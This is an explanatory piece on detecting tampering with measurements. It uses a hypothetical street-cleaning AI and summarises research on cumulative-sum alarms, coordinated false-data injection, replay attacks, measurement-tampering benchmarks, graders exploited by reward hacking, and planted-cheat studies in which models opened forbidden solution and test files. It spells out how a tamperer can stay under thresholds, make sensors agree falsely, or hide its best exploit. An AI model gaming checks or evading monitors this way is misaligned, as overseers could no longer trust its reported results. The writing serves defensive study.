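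The threshold therefore also sets how much tampering can go undetected. With only the single-reading alarm, the same tamperer could keep the residual at +15 every day and add 450 points to a street's ratings in 30 days. With k = 1 and h = 5, the residuals over 30 days can total at most 175 points without an alarm, which is 5 points a day plus a one-off 25 that brings S to its limit.

Reducing k to 0.5 would halve the daily allowance to 2.5 points. But if h stays at 5, the time between false alarms on one street falls to 931 readings, and the city gets a false alarm about every five days instead of every 18 months. Raising h to 6 increases the city's interval to about 13 days, but noise unrelated to tampering still limits how low k can usefully go.

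The right compromise depends on how much harm an inflated rating does. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues contrast attacks on information systems, which either alter the data or don't, with attacks on sensors, whose effects vary in degree. They found that many published detection schemes did nothing to limit the damage from an attacker who stays below the threshold. *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems* proposes judging a detector by how many false alarms it gives and how much harm an undetected attack can do. If adding 5 points to a street's rating only slightly increases the AI's reward, the city may be able to tolerate that. If the city pays a bonus for every street above 80, raising a street from 76 to 81 could be worth a lot.

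Some machines, such as unstable aircraft, amplify small deviations. Murguia and Ruths show that an attack on such a machine can push the estimate of its state further and further from the truth without ever setting off an alarm.

A tamperer may also set off alarms and still go unnoticed. *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020) describes attacks that set off a cumulative-sum alarm no more often than noise alone would. If the city expects a false alarm every four days and has got used to dismissing them, it could dismiss the alarms from such an attack too.

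Other tests on the same residuals can make a zero-alarm attack harder. Without tampering, residuals scatter around zero, so a residual of exactly +5 every day is suspicious. The textbook chapter describes a second cumulative sum, devised by the statistician Hawkins, that tests for changes in the size of the residuals regardless of their sign. With his settings, it would raise an alarm on the 24th day of this attack. The tamperer could avoid all these alarms by alternating between +9.5 and +0.5, which has the same average.

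The city can also average the residuals across streets. If the AI inflates all 200 ratings by 2.5 points, each street looks normal on its own, but the average of 200 independent residuals has a standard deviation of only 0.35 points. The shift is seven times as large, so the city would notice it on the first day. But weather affects many streets at once. If this leaves a shared error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the shift is only 2.4 times the noise, and the city needs several days to be sure. Averaging doesn't help against a tamperer who inflates only three ratings.

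### Testing the alarm with known tampering

The calculations so far assume a bell curve, independent errors and a correct standard deviation. To test the alarm on its own data, the city can copy the records from the trusted period, add a known inflation to some of the ratings and run the alarm on the copy. It should also run the alarm on the unaltered records to measure its false alarm rate, because the detection rate alone doesn't show whether the alarm distinguishes tampered ratings from unaltered ones.

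If the alarm catches 180 of 200 inflated streets, the city has measured a detection rate of 90%, give or take about 4 percentage points. To be 95% confident that the alarm misses fewer than 1% of inflated streets, the city needs about 300 detections in a row without a miss.

Detection time depends on how the tampering changes over time as well as on its size. A constant inflation of 10 points takes about six days to detect with k = 1 and h = 5. Inflation that starts at 1 point and grows by 1 point a day takes about 12 days if there is no noise, by which time the rating is 12 points too high. A realistic set of tests should include slow increases, tampering that stops for a few days, and tampering only on the dirtiest streets.

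Changing numbers in a database tests only the steps after the scores reach the database, so supervisors still have to put out real litter from time to time to test the cameras. The cleaning AI shouldn't learn the results of any of these tests. If it found out which inflated ratings had set off an alarm, it could work out the threshold.

### Checking GPS traffic data with Manhattan's cameras

Researchers at Columbia University have tried most of these steps on real city data. *Digital Eyes on the Road* (Tavori, Turkcan and colleagues, August 2026) compares Manhattan's street cameras with traffic data derived from GPS. Navigation services estimate congestion from the positions and speeds that phones report, so somebody who controls many phones, or software that imitates them, can make the map show a traffic jam that doesn't exist. In 2020, an artist moved dozens of phones along a road at walking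 pace. After about an hour, Google Maps showed heavy congestion there, although the road was almost free of traffic.

In this case, the GPS data are the primary monitor and the cameras are the second source. The tampering makes the road look worse instead of better, but the method is the same.

The two sources measure different things. For each stretch of road, the navigation company TomTom reports the current speed as a fraction of the speed when the road is clear. The researchers subtracted this fraction from 1, so that a higher number means more congestion. For the cameras, software counts the vehicles in small, low-resolution images every 15 seconds.

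The researchers matched each camera with every stretch of road that passed within 0.01 miles (16 metres) and averaged the congestion on those stretches, rather than assume they knew which way the camera was pointing. They then paired each vehicle count with the GPS reading nearest in time, within a fixed limit, and treated gaps as missing data. The counts were noisy, so the researchers grouped and smoothed them, and found that longer smoothing periods made the two sources agree more consistently.

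For each camera, the researchers learned how the vehicle count and the congestion normally relate, and turned each deviation into a normalised residual z. Their score is similar to a cumulative sum but covers only a limited window of recent readings:

A = (sum of max(0, z − k) over the window) / h.

Here h comes from each camera's own readings before the attack, and the alarm sounds when A exceeds 1.2. The window prevents old evidence from counting indefinitely. The windowed sum also ignores low readings, which reduce the ordinary cumulative sum. With k = 1 and readings of 2.1, −0.5 and 2.6, the ordinary sum falls back to 0 on the second reading and ends at 1.6, while the windowed sum ends at 2.7. The windowed sum therefore responds more quickly to intermittent tampering, but also to noise that goes up and down.

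To test the system, Tavori and colleagues used data from 21 to 29 April 2025. From the start of 26 April, they added a constant offset to the GPS congestion figure and left the camera counts unchanged. An offset of 0.05 is fairly small. On a street where traffic normally flows at 50 kilometres an hour, it amounts to reporting a speed 2.5 kilometres an hour too low.

The researchers removed 42 of the 265 usable cameras because unstable data, such as long gaps or erratic counts, could set off alarms even without an attack. The table gives the detection rate for the remaining 223 cameras, and the rate if the 42 removed cameras are counted as misses.

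| Offset added to congestion | Detected, of 223 cameras | Detected, of all 265 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18.8% | 16% |
| 0.05 | 91.5% | 77% |
| 0.10 | about 99% | about 83% |

Many of the cameras that missed the 0.05 offset were near the Queensboro Bridge, where traffic may vary in unusual ways. They began to detect the attack as the offset grew.

These results show that vehicle counts can reveal false speed reports, even with poor images and a rough match between cameras and roads. They are less informative about how the system would perform in use. Removing unreliable cameras is sensible, but the researchers chose which ones to remove using the same nine days of data they used for the test, which makes the remaining cameras look better than they might in another week. They also report detection rates without a false-alarm rate, so a city couldn't tell from the study how many alarms its staff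 would have to investigate.

The simulated attack began on a Saturday, after five days that ran from Monday to Friday. If cars and congestion relate differently at weekends, some of the residuals may have grown because of the weekend rather than the attack. At the two junctions that the researchers show in detail, the score stayed lower without an attack than with one, which is reassuring for those two. A longer trusted period that included several weekends would settle the question for the other junctions.

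The simulated attacks were also easier to detect because the offset was constant and began all at once. Tavori and colleagues say that gradual manipulation within the normal range of traffic is particularly hard to distinguish from the effects of rush hours, weather and events. An attacker who knew the threshold could design an attack that is harder to detect than a constant offset, and one who could also alter the camera images might leave no residual.

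The study also considered junctions with no working camera. At these, a GPS report of heavy traffic is suspicious if none of the nearest cameras shows heavy traffic. The study tested this rule at junctions that did have a camera, counting how often the camera showed heavy traffic when none of its five nearest neighbours did in that interval or the one before. For the median camera, this happened in 3.32% of its heavy-traffic intervals. The average was higher, at 8.67%, partly because of cameras near bridges and tunnels, whose most relevant neighbours may be outside Manhattan.

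At the median camera, neighbours preserved the signal in 96.68% of heavy-traffic intervals (100% minus the median unsupported rate of 3.32%). The paper's summary incorrectly describes this figure as a share of the locations tested. About 74% of the cameras had an unsupported rate of 10% or less.

Some of the agreement is also due to chance. If each neighbour independently had heavy traffic a fifth of the time, at least one of five would have it in 67% of intervals, and at least one of 12 in 93%. In the study's detailed examples, a junction with 12 neighbours had one unsupported interval out of 636, while a junction with five had 34 out of 580. The larger number of neighbours probably explains part of that difference.

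A low rate of unsupported intervals means that the neighbour check would seldom raise a false alarm about real congestion, but it doesn't show that the check would catch false congestion. During the rush hour, when most neighbours are busy anyway, a false report of heavy traffic would look normal. Measuring those misses would require the same kind of injection that the researchers used for the main system, with false congestion at a junction whose own camera they had switched off.

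## When all the sources agree because all were tampered with

The alarms described so far go off only when two readings differ. Suppose a street deserves a 50 and both sources show it. If the AI adds 10 points to the handheld rating and also edits the camera score so that the city expects 10 points more, both sources show 60. The residual is 0 before and after, so no threshold or amount of averaging will reveal the change.

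### Why altered readings can fit together

Coordinated tampering can also work on sensors that measure different things. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved this for control centres that work out the condition of a power grid from many meters. They write the readings as

z = Hx + e.

Here z is the list of meter readings (not the scaled residual of the last section), x is the list of unknown quantities, and e is the list of ordinary measurement errors. H is a table showing how much each quantity affects each meter. The control centre finds the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best, then computes the residuals z − Hx̂. If their combined size exceeds a threshold, it concludes that at least one reading is bad.

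Now suppose an attacker wants to shift the estimate by c and adds a = Hc to the readings. The best fit becomes x̂ + c, and the new residuals are

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

The new residuals are exactly the old ones, noise included, however large c is. With two sensors of one quantity, H is a column of two ones, so the attacker adds the same amount to both.

Suppose one scale weighs the litter from street A, another weighs the litter from street B, and a third at the depot weighs both loads together. There are several ways an AI could try to get credit for 10 kg it didn't collect on street A.

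| Change to the readings | Scale A | Scale B | Depot | Residual at each scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 kg | 40 kg | 70 kg | 0 |
| Add 10 kg at A | 40 kg | 40 kg | 70 kg | 3.3 kg |
| Add 10 kg at A and at the depot | 40 kg | 40 kg | 80 kg | 0 |
| Move 10 kg from B to A | 40 kg | 30 kg | 70 kg | 0 |

Tampering leaves no residual only if it alters at least two scales, so if the city protects any two of the three, tampering with the third will leave a residual. Protecting only the depot scale isn't enough, because the AI can still move recorded weight from one street to the other. In general, the protected sensors must be enough to determine all the unknown quantities by themselves.

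In the largest grid that Liu, Ning and Reiter simulated, an attacker who wanted to put a chosen error into one chosen quantity usually had to control only 10 of the 1,122 meters. The proof uses a simplified, linear model of the grid, and the attacker also has to know H, which depends on the grid's layout and is hard to obtain. An AI that manages the city's streets may find the equivalent information more easily, since the formula that turns camera scores into expected ratings could be in a file it can read.

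### Replayed readings and a secret signal

Someone who doesn't know H can instead replay old, genuine readings, which agree with each other because they were true when recorded. Sinopoli's *TRUST Security Seminar* compares this to intruders replaying old security video during a break-in.

*Active Detection against Replay Attack*, a survey by Liu, Mo and Johansson, explains that whether a detector detects a replayed recording depends on the machine. The detector predicts each reading from earlier readings and commands. In some machines, any mismatch between the prediction and the recording grows until the alarm sounds. In others, the mismatch dies away, and the alarm then sounds no more often than when nothing is wrong.

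In 2009, Mo and Sinopoli proposed a defence for the second kind of machine, in which the operator adds a small, secret random signal to the machine's commands. The operator can then recognise a recording because it shows the machine's response to an old signal instead of the current one.

The city can't send such a signal through the robots, because the cleaning AI controls them and would see it. Instead, the auditor could toss a coin for each street every morning. On heads, shortly before the inspector arrives, a worker drops enough litter to lower an honest rating by 5 points. Suppose a street's rating otherwise varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 5 points. After 36 days, the difference between the heads-day and tails-day averages has a standard deviation of 1.7 points. That difference should average 5 points if the ratings are honest and zero if they are replayed, and these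 two values are three standard deviations apart.

If the AI replays the ratings of all 200 streets, the city can detect it in a day. The city subtracts each street's usual rating and compares about 100 heads streets with about 100 tails streets. The difference between the two groups has a standard deviation of only 0.7 points.

The price is dirtier streets, by 2.5 points on average. Dropping twice as much litter would cut the 36 days to about nine but double the price. Mo and Sinopoli proved that machines face a similar trade-off. For the simplest machine, with one sensor and one command, the average squared residual, divided by its normal variance P, rises during a replay from 1 to

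1 + 2Q / (P(1 − α²)).

Here Q is the variance of the secret signal and α is the fraction of a mismatch that survives from one step to the next. If Q is 30% of P and α is 0.5, the average rises to 1.8. The factor of 2 appears because the recording contains the old signal while the prediction contains the new one. The rise in the residual and the extra cost of running the machine are both proportional to Q.

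Later designs try to avoid this drawback. Trapiello, Rotondo and colleagues, in *Detection of replay attacks in CPSs using observer-based signature compensation*, add a wave to a random selection of the readings and cancel its effect inside the control loop. The survey also describes sensors that encode their readings for the receiver to decode. For example, a camera could multiply its score by a secret factor that changes daily. Suppose it measured 2% yesterday, when the factor was 1.5, and sent 3. If today's factor is 0.5 and the AI sends the 3 again, the auditor decodes it as 6% and expects a handheld rating of 62 instead of 86. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues discuss a related defence that keeps changing the system's behaviour, which makes it harder for attackers to rely on what they know about it.

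A secret signal protects only what comes after it, so encoding a score, like signing it, doesn't protect against a mat. The dropped litter works only as long as the AI can't see it, because if a robot notices the litter and reports it, the AI can adjust the false rating to match. The survey also cites work showing that the original design fails against a class of attackers called cyber-physical adversaries, and notes that most designs need an accurate model of the machine, which can be expensive to obtain.

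### The diamond in the vault

AI developers face the same problem when every test of an AI's work gives a good result. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, say they were the first to test experimentally whether the structure of several measurements can expose tampering. They built on a 2021 thought experiment about an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors.

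Their version of the vault is a list in a short computer program, and the list contains an object called Diamond. A protector and a robber take turns acting on it. Three measurements then check whether the shiniest object in the vault is as shiny as a diamond, whether the hardest is as hard as one, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the contents. In one example, the robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock. Earlier actions have already fixed the other two results as positive, so all three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone.

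Roger and colleagues call this a *fake positive*. In a *real positive*, all the measurements are positive and the diamond is there. The task is to tell the two apart without any labelled fake positives, because in practice nobody would know which cases to label.

The developers do understand some cases. The *trusted set* contains 5,000 programs built only from 29 simple kinds of action that never cause tampering, so their measurements always match the truth. This set corresponds to the city's trusted period. The *untrusted set* has 20,000 programs that can also use 76 kinds of more complicated action. Of these programs, 40% are real positives, 10% are fake positives, 35% have only negative measurements, and 15% have measurements that conflict.

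The researchers made three more datasets:

- *Generated stories*: GPT-4 wrote stories in which an AI plans how to reach a profit target. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find on the bank's website, by calling the bank and by analysing the transactions. In some stories, the AI plans to fool the auditor.
- *Text properties*: a set of rules rewrites a passage. The task is to say whether the condition for the last rule holds. The three measurements look for the features this rule would add, but other rules can add similar ones.
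- *Function correctness*: the measurements are the results of 5 to 10 tests of a short program, and the task is to say whether the program is correct. The trusted programs are at most four lines long.

A detection method gives every case a score, which should be higher for real positives than for fake ones. The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen real positive scores higher than a randomly chosen fake one. If the real positives score 0.9 and 0.6 and the fake ones 0.7 and 0.2, the order is right in three of the four pairs, which gives 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1. The measure doesn't depend on a threshold, so anyone using the method would still have to choose one.

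Most of the methods start with a language model trained to predict the measurements from the text. To predict them well, the model may have to work out whether the diamond is there, even if nobody asks it to report that. The researchers therefore train a *probe* on the list of numbers that the model computes internally for each case. A probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The methods differ mainly in which cases they use to train the probe.

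| Method | Training | Why it might work |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted training | Train a whole model on trusted cases to predict whether all the measurements are positive | In trusted cases, this is the same as predicting the truth |
| Measurement prediction | Train a model on all cases to predict the measurements, and use its confidence that all are positive | The model may be less confident when tampering is involved |
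| Trusted probe | Keep the measurement-predicting model fixed and train a probe on trusted cases | The model may already represent the truth |
| Probe for evidence of tampering | Train a probe to separate untrusted cases with conflicting measurements from trusted cases | Successful tampering may resemble tampering that half failed |
| Dirtiness probe | Train a probe to separate trusted positives from all untrusted positives | Fake positives may look stranger than real ones |
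| Probe after concept erasure | Find the direction in which the model's numbers differ, on average, between untrusted cases with all measurements positive and the rest. Remove it, then train a probe on trusted cases | The probe can no longer rely on the measurements themselves |
| Exclusion fine-tuning | Train a model to predict each measurement in all cases, but to predict whether all are positive only in trusted cases and untrusted positives | The model doesn't learn to use signs of tampering for the overall prediction, so it may use the truth |

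The next table shows how well the models predicted whether all the measurements would be positive, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. It also shows which methods then separated real positives from fake ones.

| Dataset | Predicting the measurements | Separating real from fake positives |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 0.93 | The last four methods all beat the simpler ones |
| Generated stories | 0.91 | The probe for evidence of tampering did best. The dirtiness and erasure probes also helped, but exclusion fine-tuning did not |
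| Text properties | 0.75 | The probe for evidence of tampering and the dirtiness probe beat the simpler methods |
| Function correctness | 0.80 | The simpler methods did better than the others, but none did well |

As an upper bound, the researchers trained a probe with the correct answers, which a developer wouldn't have. The paper's results section says that no method came close to this probe on the first two datasets, but its discussion says that some almost matched it. On the stories, the trusted probe did worse than guessing, because a feature that indicated success in the trusted stories was more common in the fake positives. A city could make the same mistake if it learned what honest ratings look like only from its simplest streets.

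The results show that a model trained only on measurements can hold usable information about tampering, but they are weak evidence that a developer could rely on that information. The researchers used small models, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, and wrote the tampering into the data themselves, with no adversary trying to hide it. They also consider the diamond programs, where the methods worked best, the least realistic of the four datasets.

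### Does failed tampering leave traces?

The probe for evidence of tampering relies on failed tampering looking different from honest failure. If an AI tries to tamper with two cameras and succeeds with only one, the videos will conflict. When an honest attempt fails, all the measurements show a bad result. Conflicts should therefore indicate that the AI tried to tamper, and developers can use them to learn what tampering looks like before it succeeds completely.

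How often an AI manages to tamper with every source depends on what the sources share. Suppose it needs a separate method for each of three sources, and each method works 90% of the time, independently of the others. All three methods work in 73% of attempts and none works in 0.1%, so the sources conflict in the other 27%. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one conflict is 96%, or 26% if each method works 99% of the time. If one password opens all three records, the AI changes either all three or none, so they may never conflict.

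Roger and colleagues aren't sure that the idea is fully coherent, and they accept that some kinds of tampering may leave no evidence even when they fail. Also, if conflicts lower the AI's reward during training, the AI will tend to either succeed honestly or tamper completely, producing few of the examples of partial tampering that the probe needs. They suggest that people could make these examples by hand, or that developers could train a copy of the AI with a weaker penalty for conflicts, in a setting where it can do little harm.

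Another weakness is that someone else may cause the conflict. If vandals often put stickers on a camera and the cleaning robots remove them, the readings are accurate only because of the robots. The city would still associate that street with tampering, and might penalise the AI for preventing it.

The four datasets support the argument only loosely. The probe did best on the stories, where conflicting measurements usually mean that somebody interfered. It failed on function correctness, where a programmer's honest mistake can make some tests pass and others fail. But it also helped on the text properties, where conflicts often arise by chance, so that success must have another explanation. Individual measurements were also hardest for the models to predict on function correctness, which could explain the failure just as well.

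The researchers offer a second reason for hope, which doesn't depend on failed attempts at tampering. Untampered sources agree because they respond to the same fact, while tampering forces agreement whatever the fact is. A model that predicts the readings may therefore compute its prediction differently in the two cases, even if the readings are identical. Exclusion fine-tuning tries to use this difference, but it helped only on the diamonds dataset.

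### Measurements that the AI can't reach

The developers can keep one measurement out of the AI's reach instead of looking for signs of tampering in the readings it can alter. Programmers do this with *held-out tests*. The AI can see some of the tests for a program, while others stay hidden until it has finished. One task in the function dataset asks for a program that adds two numbers. The visible tests check that 1 + 1 gives 2 and 2 + 2 gives 4. A program that ignores the second number and doubles the first passes both, but it fails a held-out test with 1 and 3 because it returns 2 instead of 4.

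A gap between the visible and held-out test results shows that the visible result is too good, but not why. The AI may have tampered with the visible tests, written a program that works only on them, or made an honest mistake that they didn't catch.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) measured how such a gap develops during training. They trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to explain why a set of access rules allows or blocks a request. Only 124,416 situations are possible, so a computer can work out exactly which facts matter to each decision. The researchers could therefore score every explanation exactly, but they kept this score out of training and used a simpler grader to reward the model.

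One grader checked only whether the facts in an explanation were enough to settle the decision. Adding irrelevant facts never makes an explanation less sufficient, so the model learned to add them. Late in training, it would cite eight facts when only three mattered. Such an explanation gets full marks from the grader but only about 0.55 on the exact score, which combines precision (3/8) with completeness (3/3). Over 150 training steps, the grader's average score rose to 0.940 while the exact score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score instead raised it to 0.871.

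The model hadn't tampered with anything. The grader worked as designed but measured the wrong thing. Still, a developer who could see only the 0.940 would have thought the training had succeeded. A hidden measurement reveals tampering and a grader that measures the wrong thing in the same way.

Arunkumar and colleagues also tested the graders before training by giving each one pairs of explanations and counting how often it preferred the worse one. The grader that encouraged padding did so 21% of the time, and a grader that checked only whether the final decision was right did so 50% of the time, no better than chance. Training on the second grader soon stalled, since nearly every answer got full marks and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. The grader that rewarded padding did damage in all ten repeat runs, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. However, the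 size of the damage varied, and the experiments covered only one kind of task and one training method.

A hidden measurement is useful only while it stays hidden from both the AI and the process that selects the AI. Suppose the city tries 100 equally good versions of the cleaning AI, and their hidden scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the city keeps the version with the highest hidden score, that version will look about 5 points better than it is. To measure the chosen version accurately, the city needs to score it on streets it didn't use to make the choice.

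The AI may also work out that a hidden sensor exists, for example from a purchase order or a change in the inspectors' route. It is therefore safer to use a measurement the AI can't alter even if it knows about it. A supervisor's count on paper meets that condition until someone types it into a database the AI can edit.

### Planted opportunities to cheat

Hidden measurements show that a result is wrong. To find out whether an AI will cheat when it has the chance, researchers can give it one and record what it does. The city's auditor could leave the password of an unused account in a file that the cleaning AI can read. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use the account, so any login would be evidence of misuse.

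*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) builds ways to cheat into text games such as Wordle. The AI plays through a program that also gives it access to a set of files. In some games, the files contain the solution or reveal a bug the AI can exploit. In games with an opponent, they contain the opponent's instructions or let the AI change what the opponent reads. The program records each time the AI uses one of these cheats, so nobody has to judge afterwards whether it cheated.

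The 12 models took a planted opportunity to cheat in 17% of runs on average. The rate was 35% for bugs, 17% for reading the opponent's instructions, 13% for hidden solutions and 4% for altering what the opponent reads. Models cheated more in harder games. Forbidding cheating reduced the rate but not to zero, and threatening the model with replacement if it lost made little difference. When models kept their memory between games of Wordle, only three cheated at all, but once they had, they almost always did so again.

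In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied the method to 89 realistic computing tasks. They put the reference solution and the grader's tests in a folder called admin and had the operating system log every access. They ran five models on every task under five sets of instructions, for a total of 2,225 runs.

Without a warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of tasks. A general warning to avoid unintended solutions reduced this to 15.9%, and an instruction not to access solution or test files reduced it to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files in 47.7% of tasks without a warning, 59.8% with the general warning, and 16.3% with the explicit instruction. The general warning is the most realistic case, because a developer who knew about a leak would close it.

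But opening the folder isn't always cheating. The researchers describe a note in the folder as an instruction not to explore it, but the text they print only explains what the files are for. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. A developer would want to distinguish that from secretly copying the answer, but the access log records both the same way. Another model, GLM-5.2, had instructions not to read the folder's contents but decided that running the files might still be allowed.

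The true rates of cheating may also be higher than measured, because the log covers only the planted files. A model's rate on one test is a poor guide to its behaviour on another. On ImpossibleBench, a test that a model can pass only by violating its instructions, four of the same models cheated in 78–100% of cases. On EvilGenie, another test, none of the four cheated in more than 2% of cases. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often with the planted files and least often on ImpossibleBench.

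A model that ignores all 89 opportunities to cheat could still take as many as 3.3% of opportunities of that kind, at 95% confidence. An AI that recognises the trap may also leave it alone and cheat elsewhere. The city should therefore make planted accounts look like ordinary ones and not tell the AI which accounts it planted.

### Asking for one sensor to disagree

One proposal would have the AI reveal how it tampers with sensors. Suppose ten sensors monitor the diamond and the AI could tamper with all of them. Its operators tell it to take the simplest actions that make nine sensors agree and one disagree. Tampering with one sensor should be simpler than tampering with nine, so the AI probably altered the one that disagrees. The operators study how the AI tampered with it, fix the weakness and repeat the request until the AI can't tamper any more.

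The proposal is attractive because it uses only sensor readings and doesn't require anyone to know what the AI believes about the diamond. But it assumes that nine sensors are harder to alter than one. If nine of the ten store their readings in the same database, the AI may find it easier to take the diamond and edit the database than to reach the tenth sensor. The operators would still see nine sensors agree and one disagree, and they might try to repair the only accurate one. A majority vote can't identify the faulty sensors in this case, because more than half of them could be wrong.

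The simplest way to make a camera disagree with the other sensors is likely to be crude, such as putting a bag over it. By fixing that, the operators learn little about the tampering they fear, which would make all ten sensors agree. An AI could also withhold its best method and report that it had run out of ideas. The operators would then stop and believe the sensors were secure.

The request also gives the AI practice at tampering. Anthropic's 2024 experiment showed that training on milder cheating can lead to worse cheating, so using the guard itself for this exercise is risky.

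The operators can avoid some of these problems by running the exercise on a copy of the system, where they know whether the diamond is there. They can also use a different AI as the attacker and ask it to make all the sensors wrong together. The attacker could still hide some of its abilities, but the guard would get no practice at fooling the sensors.

### Repairing graders after each exploit

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to the graders of computing tasks. Its audit of 1,860 tasks from five collections shows why the approach is needed. When asked to cheat, three leading models found a way in 409 of the tasks (22%).

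The repair starts by moving the grader into a separate environment that receives only the files the task asks for. Then two AI models take turns. The first, the attacker, tries to get full marks without doing the task. It can read the grader's code, which partly makes up for being weaker than the models that may attack later. If it succeeds, the second model studies the attack and proposes a fix.

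A grader that rejects everything would be impossible to cheat and also useless, so each repair has to pass three checks:

- A reviewer confirms that it doesn't weaken the grader or change what the task requires.
- The repaired grader accepts a stored collection of honest solutions.
- An AI that hasn't seen the grader or a solution can still complete the task honestly.

After a repair is accepted, the attacker starts again on the new version. In one task, the first version of the separate grader copied the agent's whole working folder, so the agent could replace the real tests with its own. The repaired version copied only the file that the task asked the agent to change and used tests kept on the grader's side.

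The researchers repaired 102 tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna, a relatively weak model, and then tested the repaired tasks with stronger models. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5.

| Share of attempts that succeeded | Original grader | After separation | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Attacks without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attacks using published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
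| Attacks by a model that can read the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Separation provided most of the protection against published exploits but very little against an attacker that could read the code. The repairs helped against that attacker, but more than half of its attacks still succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a similar pattern, with 49.3% and 40.2% of their attacks still succeeding when they could read the code. It is therefore worth keeping the code secret even after the repairs.

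Searching for attacks again after every repair also mattered. When the researchers instead collected up to 15 successful attacks and then made a single repair, attackers who could read the code succeeded 83.3% of the time. Dropping the checks on the repair lowered that to 72.5%, but honest attempts then succeeded only 83.0% of the time because the grader failed many agents that had done nothing wrong.

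These figures show what models can do when asked to cheat, not how often they would cheat unasked. GPT-5.6 Sol also classified which attacks counted as cheating, so its mistakes affect every figure except the honest success rates. Testing a grader with only a few attempts can also make it look safer than it is. Across all the collections the researchers tested, Opus 5 could initially cheat on 295 tasks without hints. After the repairs, it failed in all three attempts on 201 of them. But if an exploit still works one time in five, three attempts will miss it about half the time.

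## What to do when the sources conflict

When an alarm goes off, the city knows that two measurements disagree, but not which one is wrong or why. It still has to decide the same day whether to give the cleaning AI its reward, where to send the robots and whom to call. Setting the order of these steps beforehand helps, because people tend to start by repairing whatever looks broken, which can destroy the evidence.

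### Five steps, in order

To limit the effects of the doubtful rating, the city first holds back the reward for that street and any payment that depends on the rating. It marks the rating as doubtful instead of deleting it. If the cumulative sum began to climb five days ago, the ratings since then are doubtful too, and the AI may already have learned from them. The city should therefore keep dated copies of the AI so that it can return to one from before the trouble began.

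The second step is to preserve the records before anyone restarts a device or wipes a lens. The auditor copies the photographs, the score that the evaluator sent, the database's change log, the camera images and the robots' movements to a system on which the AI has no account. Once a technician dries a wet lens, nobody can check whether the water explains a score of 90 for a dirty street.

When the sources conflict, a supervisor takes a third measurement by walking the whole street, lifting any mats and counting the litter by hand. Running the scoring model again on the same photograph would produce the same number. As with the random visits, the supervisor has to come quickly, and the robots have to stay off the street until the visit is over.

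With three measurements, the city can look for the cause by tracing the rating from the street to the reward. If the evaluator's memory holds a 50 but the database holds a 90, something changed the number between the two. If both hold a 90, the problem is in the scene, the lens or the scoring model, and a spare evaluator at the same spot can help determine which.

Last, the city restores trust in the source, but only after repeating the test with a known amount of litter. It is not enough for the two scores to agree again, because a tamperer who has noticed the investigation may pause. The city also sends extra supervisors to that street for a few weeks.

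### Running the service in the meantime

Finding the cause may take days, and the streets still need cleaning. The city has four main options.

| Rule | What the city does | When it works well | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | The AI sends out no robots | The system has a safe stopped state | Anyone who can cause an alarm can halt the service |
| Continue on the safer reading | It assumes the lower of the two ratings | An error in one direction costs much less than in the other | Both readings may be too high |
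| Continue with reduced authority | The AI can send extra robots but can't cancel a scheduled cleaning | Most of its actions are harmless or easy to reverse | Many small permitted actions can add up |
| Hand over to a person | A dispatcher takes over | The person has time, information and recent practice | The person sees the same false reading, or too many alarms at once |

For a single street, trusting the lower rating is safer, because cleaning a clean street wastes only an hour of a robot's time. Across the city, it is less clear that this is safer, since robots sent to clean streets are unavailable elsewhere. In some systems, errors in either direction are dangerous. An angle-of-attack reading that is too high may cause an aircraft's computer to push the nose down for no reason, as happened near Pamplona, and one that is too low may keep the computer from preventing a stall, as happened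 at Perpignan.

Stopping is dangerous when the process needs constant control, such as flying an aircraft, or when harm builds up during the stop. If the robots stand idle for two weeks in autumn, leaves can block the drains before a storm. The stopped system can also be a hazard itself, for example if the robots block a road that a fire engine needs.

The city should therefore prepare a fallback that doesn't use ratings, such as a fixed timetable on which robots clean every street twice a week. This wastes some effort, but false ratings can't affect it. The city can also set different rules for learning and cleaning. Pausing the AI's learning for a few days does little harm, so the city can do that at every serious alarm and keep the robots working to the timetable.

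### Most alarms have an innocent cause

Observing 200 streets for 50 weeks produces 10,000 *street-weeks*. Suppose that 10 of them involve tampering, 30 a faulty handheld evaluator and 60 a faulty camera. The alarm goes off in 90% of each group and in about 0.1% of the street-weeks when nothing is wrong.

| What is happening | Street-weeks | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 10 | 9 |
| Faulty handheld evaluator | 30 | 27 |
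| Faulty camera | 60 | 54 |
| Nothing | 9,900 | about 10 |
| Total | 10,000 | about 100 |

Only 9 of the 100 alarms come from tampering, even though 90% of tampering sets off an alarm. Tampering is so rare that innocent causes produce most of the alarms.

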